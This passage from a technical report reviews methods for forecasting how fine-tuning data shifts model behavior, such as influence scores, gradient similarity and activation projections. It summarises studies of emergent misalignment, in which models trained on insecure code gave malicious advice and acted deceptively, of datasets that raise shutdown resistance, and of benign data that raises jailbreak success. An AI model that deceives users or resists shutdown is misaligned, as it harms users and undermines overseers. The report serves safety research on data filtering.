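Δφ ≈ Σᵢ ∇φᵀuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_φ uⱼ

where H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. The first sum grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the second can grow with its square. Suppose each of n near-identical refusals raises φ by 0.1 according to the first sum, and the second sum subtracts 0.001 × n².

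| Number of examples | Sum of individual effects | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |

The interactions are negligible for one example but halve the total for 50. In the last row, the second-order estimate predicts no effect from a hundred refusals. This is unlikely, so the second-order estimate is also outside the range in which it works.

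Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which was an image classifier. They chose groups of similar examples to remove, then retrained. The rank correlation between the simple sum of the examples' predicted effects and the actual effect of removing them ranged from strong to near zero. Adding the pair terms raised it by up to 0.67.

They also used both versions to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks.

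| Choice of data | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 56.46 | 63.00 |
| Highest individual influence | 19.35 | 48.66 | 57.31 |
| With interactions | 52.69 | 63.43 | 66.85 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. In small image networks, the same rule selected examples from only a few classes, so redundancy among the chosen examples is a likely cause here too.

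Examples can also strengthen each other. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found redundancy between near-duplicate training images and synergy between images of different classes that together define a boundary. Heo and colleagues prove that, in classifiers, similar examples overlap in effect if they have the same label and strengthen each other if their labels differ. By analogy, a refusal to help kill a person and an answer about killing a Python process could together teach the model more than the sum of their separate effects.

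Redundancy can also hide the cause of a problem. If a hundred refusals all teach the same unwanted habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero. The developer has to score them as a group to see their effect.

### Exact gradients that don't help

Even an exact gradient can predict the effect of a large step badly. Suppose φ = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), a steady rise with a tiny ripple. The slope at x = 0 is 11 because the ripple is steep there, so the linear prediction is that φ will rise by 11 when x increases by 1. It actually rises by only about 1.01.

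Training can be similarly erratic, and Engstrom and colleagues devised a score to measure this. They compare three runs, one on the original data, one with a small change to the data, and one with twice that change. For each parameter, they check whether the first and second halves of the change moved it in the same direction, then average the results, giving more weight to parameters that moved more. A score of 1 means every parameter kept its direction, and −1 means every parameter reversed.

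For an image classifier, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradients were more useful in setups with higher scores. When they changed the training data in the direction of the gradient, the loss they were trying to raise increased more in these setups. They recommend trying several modifications to the setup and keeping the combination with the best score.

### Small differences that grow

Erratic gradients are one sign of a more general instability. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that were identical except for a small change to one of them, using the same batches for both. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to lead an image classifier to a different solution. They tested whether the solutions differed by averaging the two networks in various proportions and checking whether the loss of the averaged networks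 rose. The same change made after 0.5% of the training had a much smaller effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found a turning point in training, after which small changes mattered far less.

Fine-tuning starts well past this early phase, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones. But longer pretraining didn't always improve stability. When they fine-tuned BERT from three pretraining checkpoints, the last was the least stable on two of five tasks. They saw a similar decline with OLMo on math problems. For image classifiers trained from scratch, larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate improved stability, while Adam and weight decay, which AdamW combines, reduced it.

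Language models can also have sensitive periods later in pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu and colleagues changed the weights of a small model by about one part in 100,000 and continued training for 200 steps. At a sensitive checkpoint, this changed the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases, although the validation loss stayed nearly the same. It also changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test with two options per question. Accuracy stayed at 56.0%, so 14 answers must have become right and 14 wrong.

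After 1,000 steps, the two versions disagreed on about 27% of next tokens if the change came at the sensitive checkpoint, and on 1 to 1.5% if it came at a stable one. In OLMo-1B, a larger model, they disagreed on about 2.3%.

These responses were clearly not proportional to the size of the weight change. Averaged over checkpoints, making the change a hundred times larger barely altered how far apart the two runs ended up. Liu and colleagues therefore measured later differences by training both versions instead of extrapolating the tangent-linear calculation. An average over many prompts may stay predictable even when the answers to individual prompts do not.

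#### The comparison with weather forecasts

Weather adjoints have a similar limit, generally three days or less in the Navy's system, but the comparison with training fails in several ways.

In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow roughly exponentially until they become large. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in the distance between their paired networks, but the gradient that Lee and colleagues carried back through a long pretraining run did grow exponentially. The two studies used different models, but their results suggest that the linear calculation can greatly exaggerate the true sensitivity over a long run.

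Unlike the atmosphere, training also tends to become more stable as it goes on. Developers have options that weather forecasters lack, such as using a lower learning rate or a larger batch, starting from a different checkpoint, or repeating the run with identical batches. How far ahead a training forecast is useful therefore depends partly on the developer's choices.

### Randomness between runs

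Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how far noise in retraining lowers a measured correlation. They compared how much a model's output varies with the random seed and with the choice of training subset. If λ is the first variance divided by the second, and the researcher averages R retrained models per subset, then

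measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The last two columns show what the formula gives for a method whose true correlation is 1.

| Model and task | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The ratio λ is larger when the researcher removes fewer examples.

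Ilyas and Engstrom, who fixed the seed in their tests, call the error from random training irreducible, because it doesn't depend on the data.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that some training examples drastically change the distribution of results over many runs without changing its average. For instance, a forecast of the average rate of unwanted refusals would miss the effect of a batch that left that average at 5% but made one run in ten end at 30%.

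Error bars on test scores usually reflect only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same LoRA fine-tuning with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance those error bars cover.

### Behaviors that flip at a threshold

Log-odds usually change smoothly, but a model's answer can change abruptly. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so its answer flips when the log-odds cross zero. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a request are −0.35, and each batch raises them by 0.1. The model still answers after three batches but refuses after the fourth, although the probability of refusal has risen only from 41% to 51%.

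The number of answers that flip depends on how close each prompt's log-odds of refusal were to zero before the update. Suppose a batch raises the log-odds by 0.2 on each of 100 prompts. About 2 answers flip if the prompts start out evenly spread between −5 and 5, and about 40 flip if they start out evenly spread between −0.5 and 0. A developer can't get this number from the average φ alone, but can estimate it by adding the predicted change to each prompt's current log-odds and counting how many cross zero.

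Long responses make the jumps larger, because one different token can change every token after it. If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token response has only a 37% chance of staying the same. In Liu and colleagues' small model, only 0.8% of greedy responses stayed the same after the tiny change at the sensitive checkpoint.

The log-odds themselves may also change abruptly during training. Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that models learn the directions responsible for this behavior within a narrow window of training steps. A gradient computed before such a window could miss most of the change within it.

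*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did not find a reproducible internal transition of this kind. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on response length. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. So an apparent threshold can come from an incidental property of the data.

### Fine-tuning that changes the model's features

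A prediction from the current model assumes that each example's gradient will keep pointing in the same direction. But if fine-tuning changes the features that the model's layers compute, the gradients change too.

Chang and colleagues found that the initial gradients can point the wrong way. In Qwen3-4B, the gradients for a fact and for its negation have an average cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. A small step that makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" therefore tends to make it more likely after "The capital of France is not" as well. Learning the difference requires a carefully chosen update or changes beyond the linear range.

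Refusal training may have a similar problem. A dangerous request and a harmless one can share most of their words, so a forecast from the initial gradients could overstate the spillover between them if the model later learns to tell them apart. But Lu and colleagues found that the link between toxic and toxic-looking prompts stayed fairly stable throughout refusal training.

There is also evidence that features often change little. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues describe fine-tuning with a distance penalty using a linearized model whose features are fixed as the gradients of the original model. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors of 0.0008 to 0.018 on two simple tasks, for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Neither result covers long fine-tuning aimed at a large change in behavior.

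Methods that follow the whole run, such as AdamW-influence and MAGIC, recompute the gradients at every step, so they account for features that change during the reference run. But if the reference run leaves out the new examples, these methods can't account for features that only those examples would create.

### Checking a prediction

The simplest check is to halve the step. Take the planned step on a copy of the model, take a step half as large on another copy, and measure φ after each. If the response is linear, the half step produces half the change. If φ also has some curvature, the two measurements are enough to separate the parts:

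linear part = 4 × (change from half step) − (change from full step)

In the earlier example with a curvature of 30, the full step raised φ by 0.133, and a half step would raise it by 0.05. The ratio is 2.7, whereas a linear change would give 2. The formula gives a linear part of 0.067, which matches the original prediction, and the remaining 0.067 is the nonlinear part.

A good way to test the linear prediction over a whole run is to train three times with the same seed, giving the new examples weights of 0, ½ and 1. This is better than halving the learning rate, which changes the effect of every example, not just the new ones. If raising the weight from 0 to ½ increases unwanted refusals by 3 percentage points, and raising it from ½ to 1 increases them by only 1, the effect is leveling off, and a forecast from the zero-weight run will be too high. Engstrom and colleagues make a similar comparison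 of three runs, but they measure the parameters instead of the behavior.

The developer should also compare some predictions with trial runs. A few trials can reveal a wrong sign or a gross error in size, but they say little about ranking. Vary and colleagues show that the usual rank correlation, ρ, is biased when there are few trials, and they correct it with

ρ_corrected = ((M + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (M − 2)

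where M is the number of trials and τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, 32 trials with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. With only 4 trials, the typical error was about 3%, but that was for an average over many test examples.

The correction removes the bias on average, but a developer with a single φ has no such average. In the example from the start, with five batches and two neighbors swapped, ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8, so the corrected value is 1. Five batches are too few to distinguish a good ranking from a perfect one.

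Random noise needs a separate correction. Vary and colleagues train two models with different seeds on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences within each pair, and subtract it. This was as accurate as using the usual five seeds and took between a half and a fifth as many training runs in total.

The trials should resemble the decision the developer faces. If the plan is to delete the 50 refusals with the worst scores, deleting 50 random ones is too easy a test. Repeating the unchanged fine-tuning with several seeds also helps, because it shows how large a change must be before a single trial can confirm it.

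## Tests on fine-tuning that changes safety-relevant behavior

Most of the accuracy figures so far are for losses on ordinary text or images. A convincing safety test would require predicting a change in a behavior such as refusal before training, then training the model to check, and showing that the prediction is more accurate than a simpler one. Few studies do all of this, and most of those that come close train on harmful or neutral data instead of refusals.

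### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws that users had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes.

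Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. This is probably the hardest change to forecast, because a careless file permission has no obvious connection to bad advice about a marriage. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reveal a connection. They scored each of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of harmful responses that the fine-tuned models had given to ordinary questions.

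This is close to the one-step formula with φ as the log-probability of the harmful responses, but the method compresses the gradients, uses only the last four blocks and ignores the optimizer. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Gradients from the original model | Gradients from the misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
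| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

Scores computed with gradients from the original models barely distinguished insecure examples from secure ones. In Mistral, the secure examples scored higher slightly more often. Four smaller Qwen models that had not been trained on insecure code gave values between 0.507 and 0.590. Someone making a forecast before fine-tuning would have had even less information, because the harmful responses used in the test came from the fine-tuned models. The weak results are consistent with the earlier concern that fine-tuning can change a model's features.

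The value also depended on the choice of φ. It fell from 0.604 to 0.247 when Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Qwen model's gradients with harmful responses written by Mistral, so the secure code usually looked more dangerous than the insecure code.

Emergent misalignment also has a threshold. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples with varying shares of incorrect responses. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect responses for health advice, but only at 75% for code. An internal signal appeared at lower shares, where the evaluation still found no misaligned responses. A φ based on the model's activations could therefore reveal a change that a count of bad responses misses, but extrapolating either measure linearly would be risky.

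### Finding the most harmful examples after training

Influence scores computed from a finished model can help a developer decide which training data to remove before trying again, though they can't forecast the run that produced the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this use on sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education.

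The researchers used a score-function estimator to compute φ. The misaligned model answered each of 44 questions ten times, and another model scored the answers. The researchers weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's score minus the average score for that question. They combined φ with EK-FAC to score the training examples, then removed some of the examples and retrained OLMo 3 7B twelve times per setting, with different seeds and data orders. The table shows the results for career advice.

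| Removed from the training data | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses, worked poorly here because all the advice was bad and the examples differed mainly in how much they affected the model. Removing the low-influence examples made the model worse even though they were harmful too, presumably because the remaining examples had stronger effects on average.

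The ranking also predicted misalignment in the middle of the range. When Paulo and colleagues trained on each tenth of the ranked data separately, the misalignment rate tended to fall with the predicted influence. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

These effects were far from proportional to the amount of data, so the examples did not each contribute a fixed amount. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, while training on 1% produced little.

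Scores from models trained with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiments, MAGIC's rankings of individual text blocks hardly matched across seeds. The data and methods were different, but influence scores from a finished model may carry over to the next run better than scores that follow every step of one run. The finished-model scores carried over less well between different models. Some correlations were negative for career and education advice, and another model's scores were generally less useful than the model's own.

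### Predicting from activations

Gradients from the original model did badly on insecure code, but its activations may also contain useful information. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, represent a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy by a direction v in the model's activations. To predict how a training example will shift the trait, they compare the response in the training data with the one that the model would write itself:

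projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

Here a is the average activation at one layer. Suppose the training response has a projection of 3 on the "evil" direction. If the model's own response has a projection of 1, the difference is 2, and training should make the model more evil. If its own response also has a projection of 3, the difference is zero, and training should not move the model along this direction. The bracket is similar to an innovation in weather forecasting.

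Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how this differs from a gradient calculation. Let φ be the projection of the activations on v for some test prompt. If one ignores curvature, the first-order effect of a training example on φ is proportional to

vᵀ M d, with M = J_test J_trainᵀ

where d is the direction in which the example pushes its own activations, and each J gives the slopes of the activations with respect to the parameters. M does for activations what Ren and Sutherland's matrix K does for outputs, linking the training example to the test prompt. The projection difference replaces M with the identity matrix and d with the difference between the two responses.

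This removes the part of the calculation that determines how far a change spreads to other prompts. The test prompt no longer appears in the formula, so the prediction is the same for every prompt. A developer could use it to predict that training on a thousand refusals will make the model more likely to refuse, but not whether the change will be larger for dangerous requests than for harmless ones.

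The shortcut still worked in some retraining tests. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets that were each half harmful, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Projections computed from the original model did better than influence functions when the training topic was close to the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but became unreliable when the topic was distant, as with mistakes in school math. A method that kept the gradients and used the projection on v as φ did best overall.

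The projections are also much faster than the gradient methods. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 seconds with a version that leaves out the model's own response. The gradient methods took almost 1,200 seconds, not counting the time to compute the curvature.

#### Adding the data's average activation

*From Data to Behavior* also forecasts from the original model. Its method averages the model's activations over the training examples, adds a multiple of this average to the activations on the test prompts, and measures how the responses change. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B and four datasets that gave no obvious sign of the preference they taught.

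| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close, the third has the right direction but is far too small, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer could not know before training which multiple would produce it.

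In the same study, the predicted rate of unsafe responses after fine-tuning the model on insecure code was 44.85%, close to the actual 45.40%. But fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate even more, from 40.75% to 47.85%, so the test didn't isolate the effect of insecure code.

Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations instead of retraining it, may have more predictable side effects than fine-tuning. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviors in three models. They forecast the direction of a side effect from the unsteered model's activations much more accurately than simple baselines did. This result may not carry over to fine-tuning, which changes the parameters over many steps.

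### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025. They had a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a preference for cats, generate sequences of random numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

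They explain the effect with a first-order argument, which requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters. In simplified form, suppose the teacher takes one small step, δ = ε∇φ, which raises its trait φ. On the student's training inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs. If the student takes one gradient step toward those outputs on a squared-error loss, its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ, and its trait changes by

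Δφ ≈ ∇φ · ηJᵀJδ = (η/ε) ‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, whatever the training inputs are. For example, if the trait φ is the sum of two parameters and the teacher raises each by 0.1, φ rises by 0.2 in the teacher. If the number sequences depend only on the first parameter, the student learns to raise only that one, by up to 0.1. The student's φ then rises by at most half as much as the teacher's, even though the student never saw an example of the trait.

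The argument doesn't apply if the two models start from different parameters, because the gap between their outputs then mostly reflects that difference. It also covers only one small step. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the results of longer fine-tuning runs depend heavily on the training setup. They gave the teacher its trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, and trained students on 10,000 number sequences.

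LoRA's rank determines how many independent directions the added parameters can use to change a layer. For a preference for wolves, which started at 8.9%, the students of Qwen2.5-7B ended up as follows:

| LoRA rank | Responses that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the system prompt, and at rank 32 the rate was only 12.9% when they left out the one the student had seen in training.

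A developer who plans to use LoRA therefore needs gradients with respect to the LoRA parameters, at the planned rank, and a φ that includes the deployment system prompt. Even then, a one-step forecast may miss the effects of later steps. The first-order argument also applies to full fine-tuning, but evidently the transferred effect there was too small to see or later steps undid it.

### Filtering ordinary fine-tuning data

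Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. He et al. (2024) chose 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. According to Reddy et al., training on these examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and math questions.

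Reddy and colleagues applied a similar idea to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3. They used an untuned model with 0.6 billion parameters to score each example by how closely its gradient matched those of unsafe responses. Scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the top-scoring 20% and called the resulting dataset SafeTulu. They also fine-tuned four larger models and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

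| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

This is the strongest evidence here for scoring data before training, because SafeTulu did best in all four models, none of which supplied the gradients. A second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, also succeeded least often with SafeTulu in each model. Compared with training on all the data, SafeTulu's refusal rate on OR-Bench's harmless requests differed by −3.8 to +1.6 percentage points. Given the variation between runs, these differences don't clearly show that SafeTulu made the models refuse these requests more or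 less often.

The comparison with the AI judge slightly favors the gradient method, because 20% was the best amount to remove for the gradient method but not for the judge. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing 10% gave success rates of 33.7% for the gradient method and 35.0% for the judge, a difference within the noise. At each method's best setting, the gradient method still had the lower rate, 30.3% against 35.0%. But its scores only rank the examples and don't indicate how many to remove, and removing 40% brought the rate back up to 39.0%, slightly above that for the full dataset.

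It is also unclear what the scores measure. SafeTulu left out about 40% of the examples in two subsets that mostly concern harmful requests. The omitted examples include a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. An example's similarity to an unsafe response may therefore partly reflect a shared topic. The method of He et al. subtracts the similarity to safe responses, which should reduce this problem, but it worked less well.

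Kowal and colleagues also filtered real data, the OpenAssistant conversations, before training Qwen2-7B. Training on all of it raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Training on just the 5% that their fastest projection method rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

Results are more mixed when the aim is to find harmful examples after training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones, then tried to trace harmful responses back to the harmful examples. Most gradient methods did poorly, though LESS had moderate success. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest improved safety more than removing WildGuard's top 30. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025)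 ranks benign examples before fine-tuning, using the model's internal representations instead of gradients.

### Reading the data or running a small trial

The simplest way to forecast what fine-tuning will change is to read the training data. Topic alone is a poor guide, even for neutral data. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets and tested each resulting model on a range of tasks. Training on code raised accuracy on school math problems by 9.4 percentage points, while training on arithmetic raised it by 3.6. Training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on another set of product reviews from 63.55% to 39.95%. They attribute many of these side effects to properties such as response length and label balance. They measured the effects after training and didn't try to forecast them.

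In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but raise the rate of an unwanted or odd behavior, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, in models trained on them. For 64 of these datasets, they asked machine learning researchers and an AI model to read the data and pick the behavior it raises from a list of eight.

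| Forecaster | Picked any behavior that the data caused | Picked the behavior that the data was designed to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing does well in the first column because many of the datasets cause several behaviors. About 67% of them increased resistance to shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. The AI model also got most of its additional correct answers by giving that answer. The second column therefore measures skill better, and the AI model was still clearly ahead there. The test was also harder than judging ordinary data, because the search for these datasets favored ones whose side effects AI judges failed to predict.

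Ye and colleagues used the one-step calculation in one of their methods for creating the datasets. They trained a language model to write examples and rewarded each one according to the gradient of φ with respect to the example's weight in a single fine-tuning step. φ was the log-probability of answers that show the behavior minus that of neutral answers. The method succeeded consistently across the eight behaviors, which suggests that one-step gradients contain useful information about a short fine-tuning run. But they kept only datasets that worked when they trained a model on them, so the result doesn't show how often the gradients were right.

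The other simple way to forecast a side effect is a small trial run. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on larger models. For 82% of the datasets, the behavior also increased in a related 14-billion-parameter model. This result doesn't measure how often a small model would miss a side effect that appears in a larger one. Among datasets whose effect no AI reader had predicted, 53% produced the effect in all five of the other models, compared with 84% of those the readers had predicted. Some datasets failed to reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again, so a single trial can mislead.

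A developer can also run a trial by fine-tuning on a small part of the data. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, training on a random 5% would have revealed the misalignment with about a twentieth of the compute. This might fail if only a small share of the data were harmful, because the trial could include too little harmful data to reach the threshold. For Qwen3-14B, the forecasts in *From Data to Behavior* took about a fifth to a quarter as much GPU time as complete LoRA runs, so a trial on 5% of the data could well take less GPU time than the forecast.

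### Which tests concern safety training

The table compares the main tests. "Before" means the method needed only the data and a model not yet trained on it.

| Study | Training data | Models and behavior | Prediction made | How scored | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | Harmful | Mistral 24B, Qwen 32B; misalignment | Before and after, using responses from the finished model | Separating insecure from secure code | Chance |
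| Reddy and colleagues, SafeTulu | Mostly neutral, some refusals | Four models, 1B to 8B; resistance to attacks | Before | Retraining | Random removal, AI judge, earlier gradient method |
| Paulo and colleagues | Harmful | OLMo 3 7B and ten others; misalignment | After | Retraining | Random removal, WildGuard |
| Kowal and colleagues | Half harmful, or real conversations | Qwen and Llama, 7B and 8B; "evil", sycophancy | Before for projections, after for gradients | Retraining | Influence functions |
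| *From Data to Behavior* | Neutral in appearance, or code | Three models, 12B to 32B; preferences, unsafe responses | Before, but with the best setting chosen afterward | Predicted and actual rates | Keywords, GPT-4o, random activations |
| Ye and colleagues | Neutral in appearance | Qwen3 1.7B; eight behaviors | Before, by reading | Correct choices from a list | Chance |
| Luo and colleagues | General instructions | Four models, 1B to 7B; abstention, refusal | After | Retraining | Random examples |

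None of these studies took a new set of refusals and predicted how much training on it would increase refusals of harmless requests. Luo and colleagues studied the most similar behavior, but they computed their scores from a finished model, and the scores were poor predictors of the effects of reweighting. SafeTulu is the closest in timing, but it tests which existing examples to remove, and its scores rank examples without estimating the size of any change. Lu and colleagues studied refusal training and its spillover, but they measured the link between prompts and did not forecast the result.

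The effects of refusal training may be easier to forecast than emergent misalignment, because its main side effect is on prompts that resemble the training data, and the link between those prompts and the training data was fairly stable. The gradient signal for insecure code appeared only once the model was misaligned. But in the bad-advice experiments, 5% of the examples produced the full effect, which suggests that a thousand refusals could be highly redundant.
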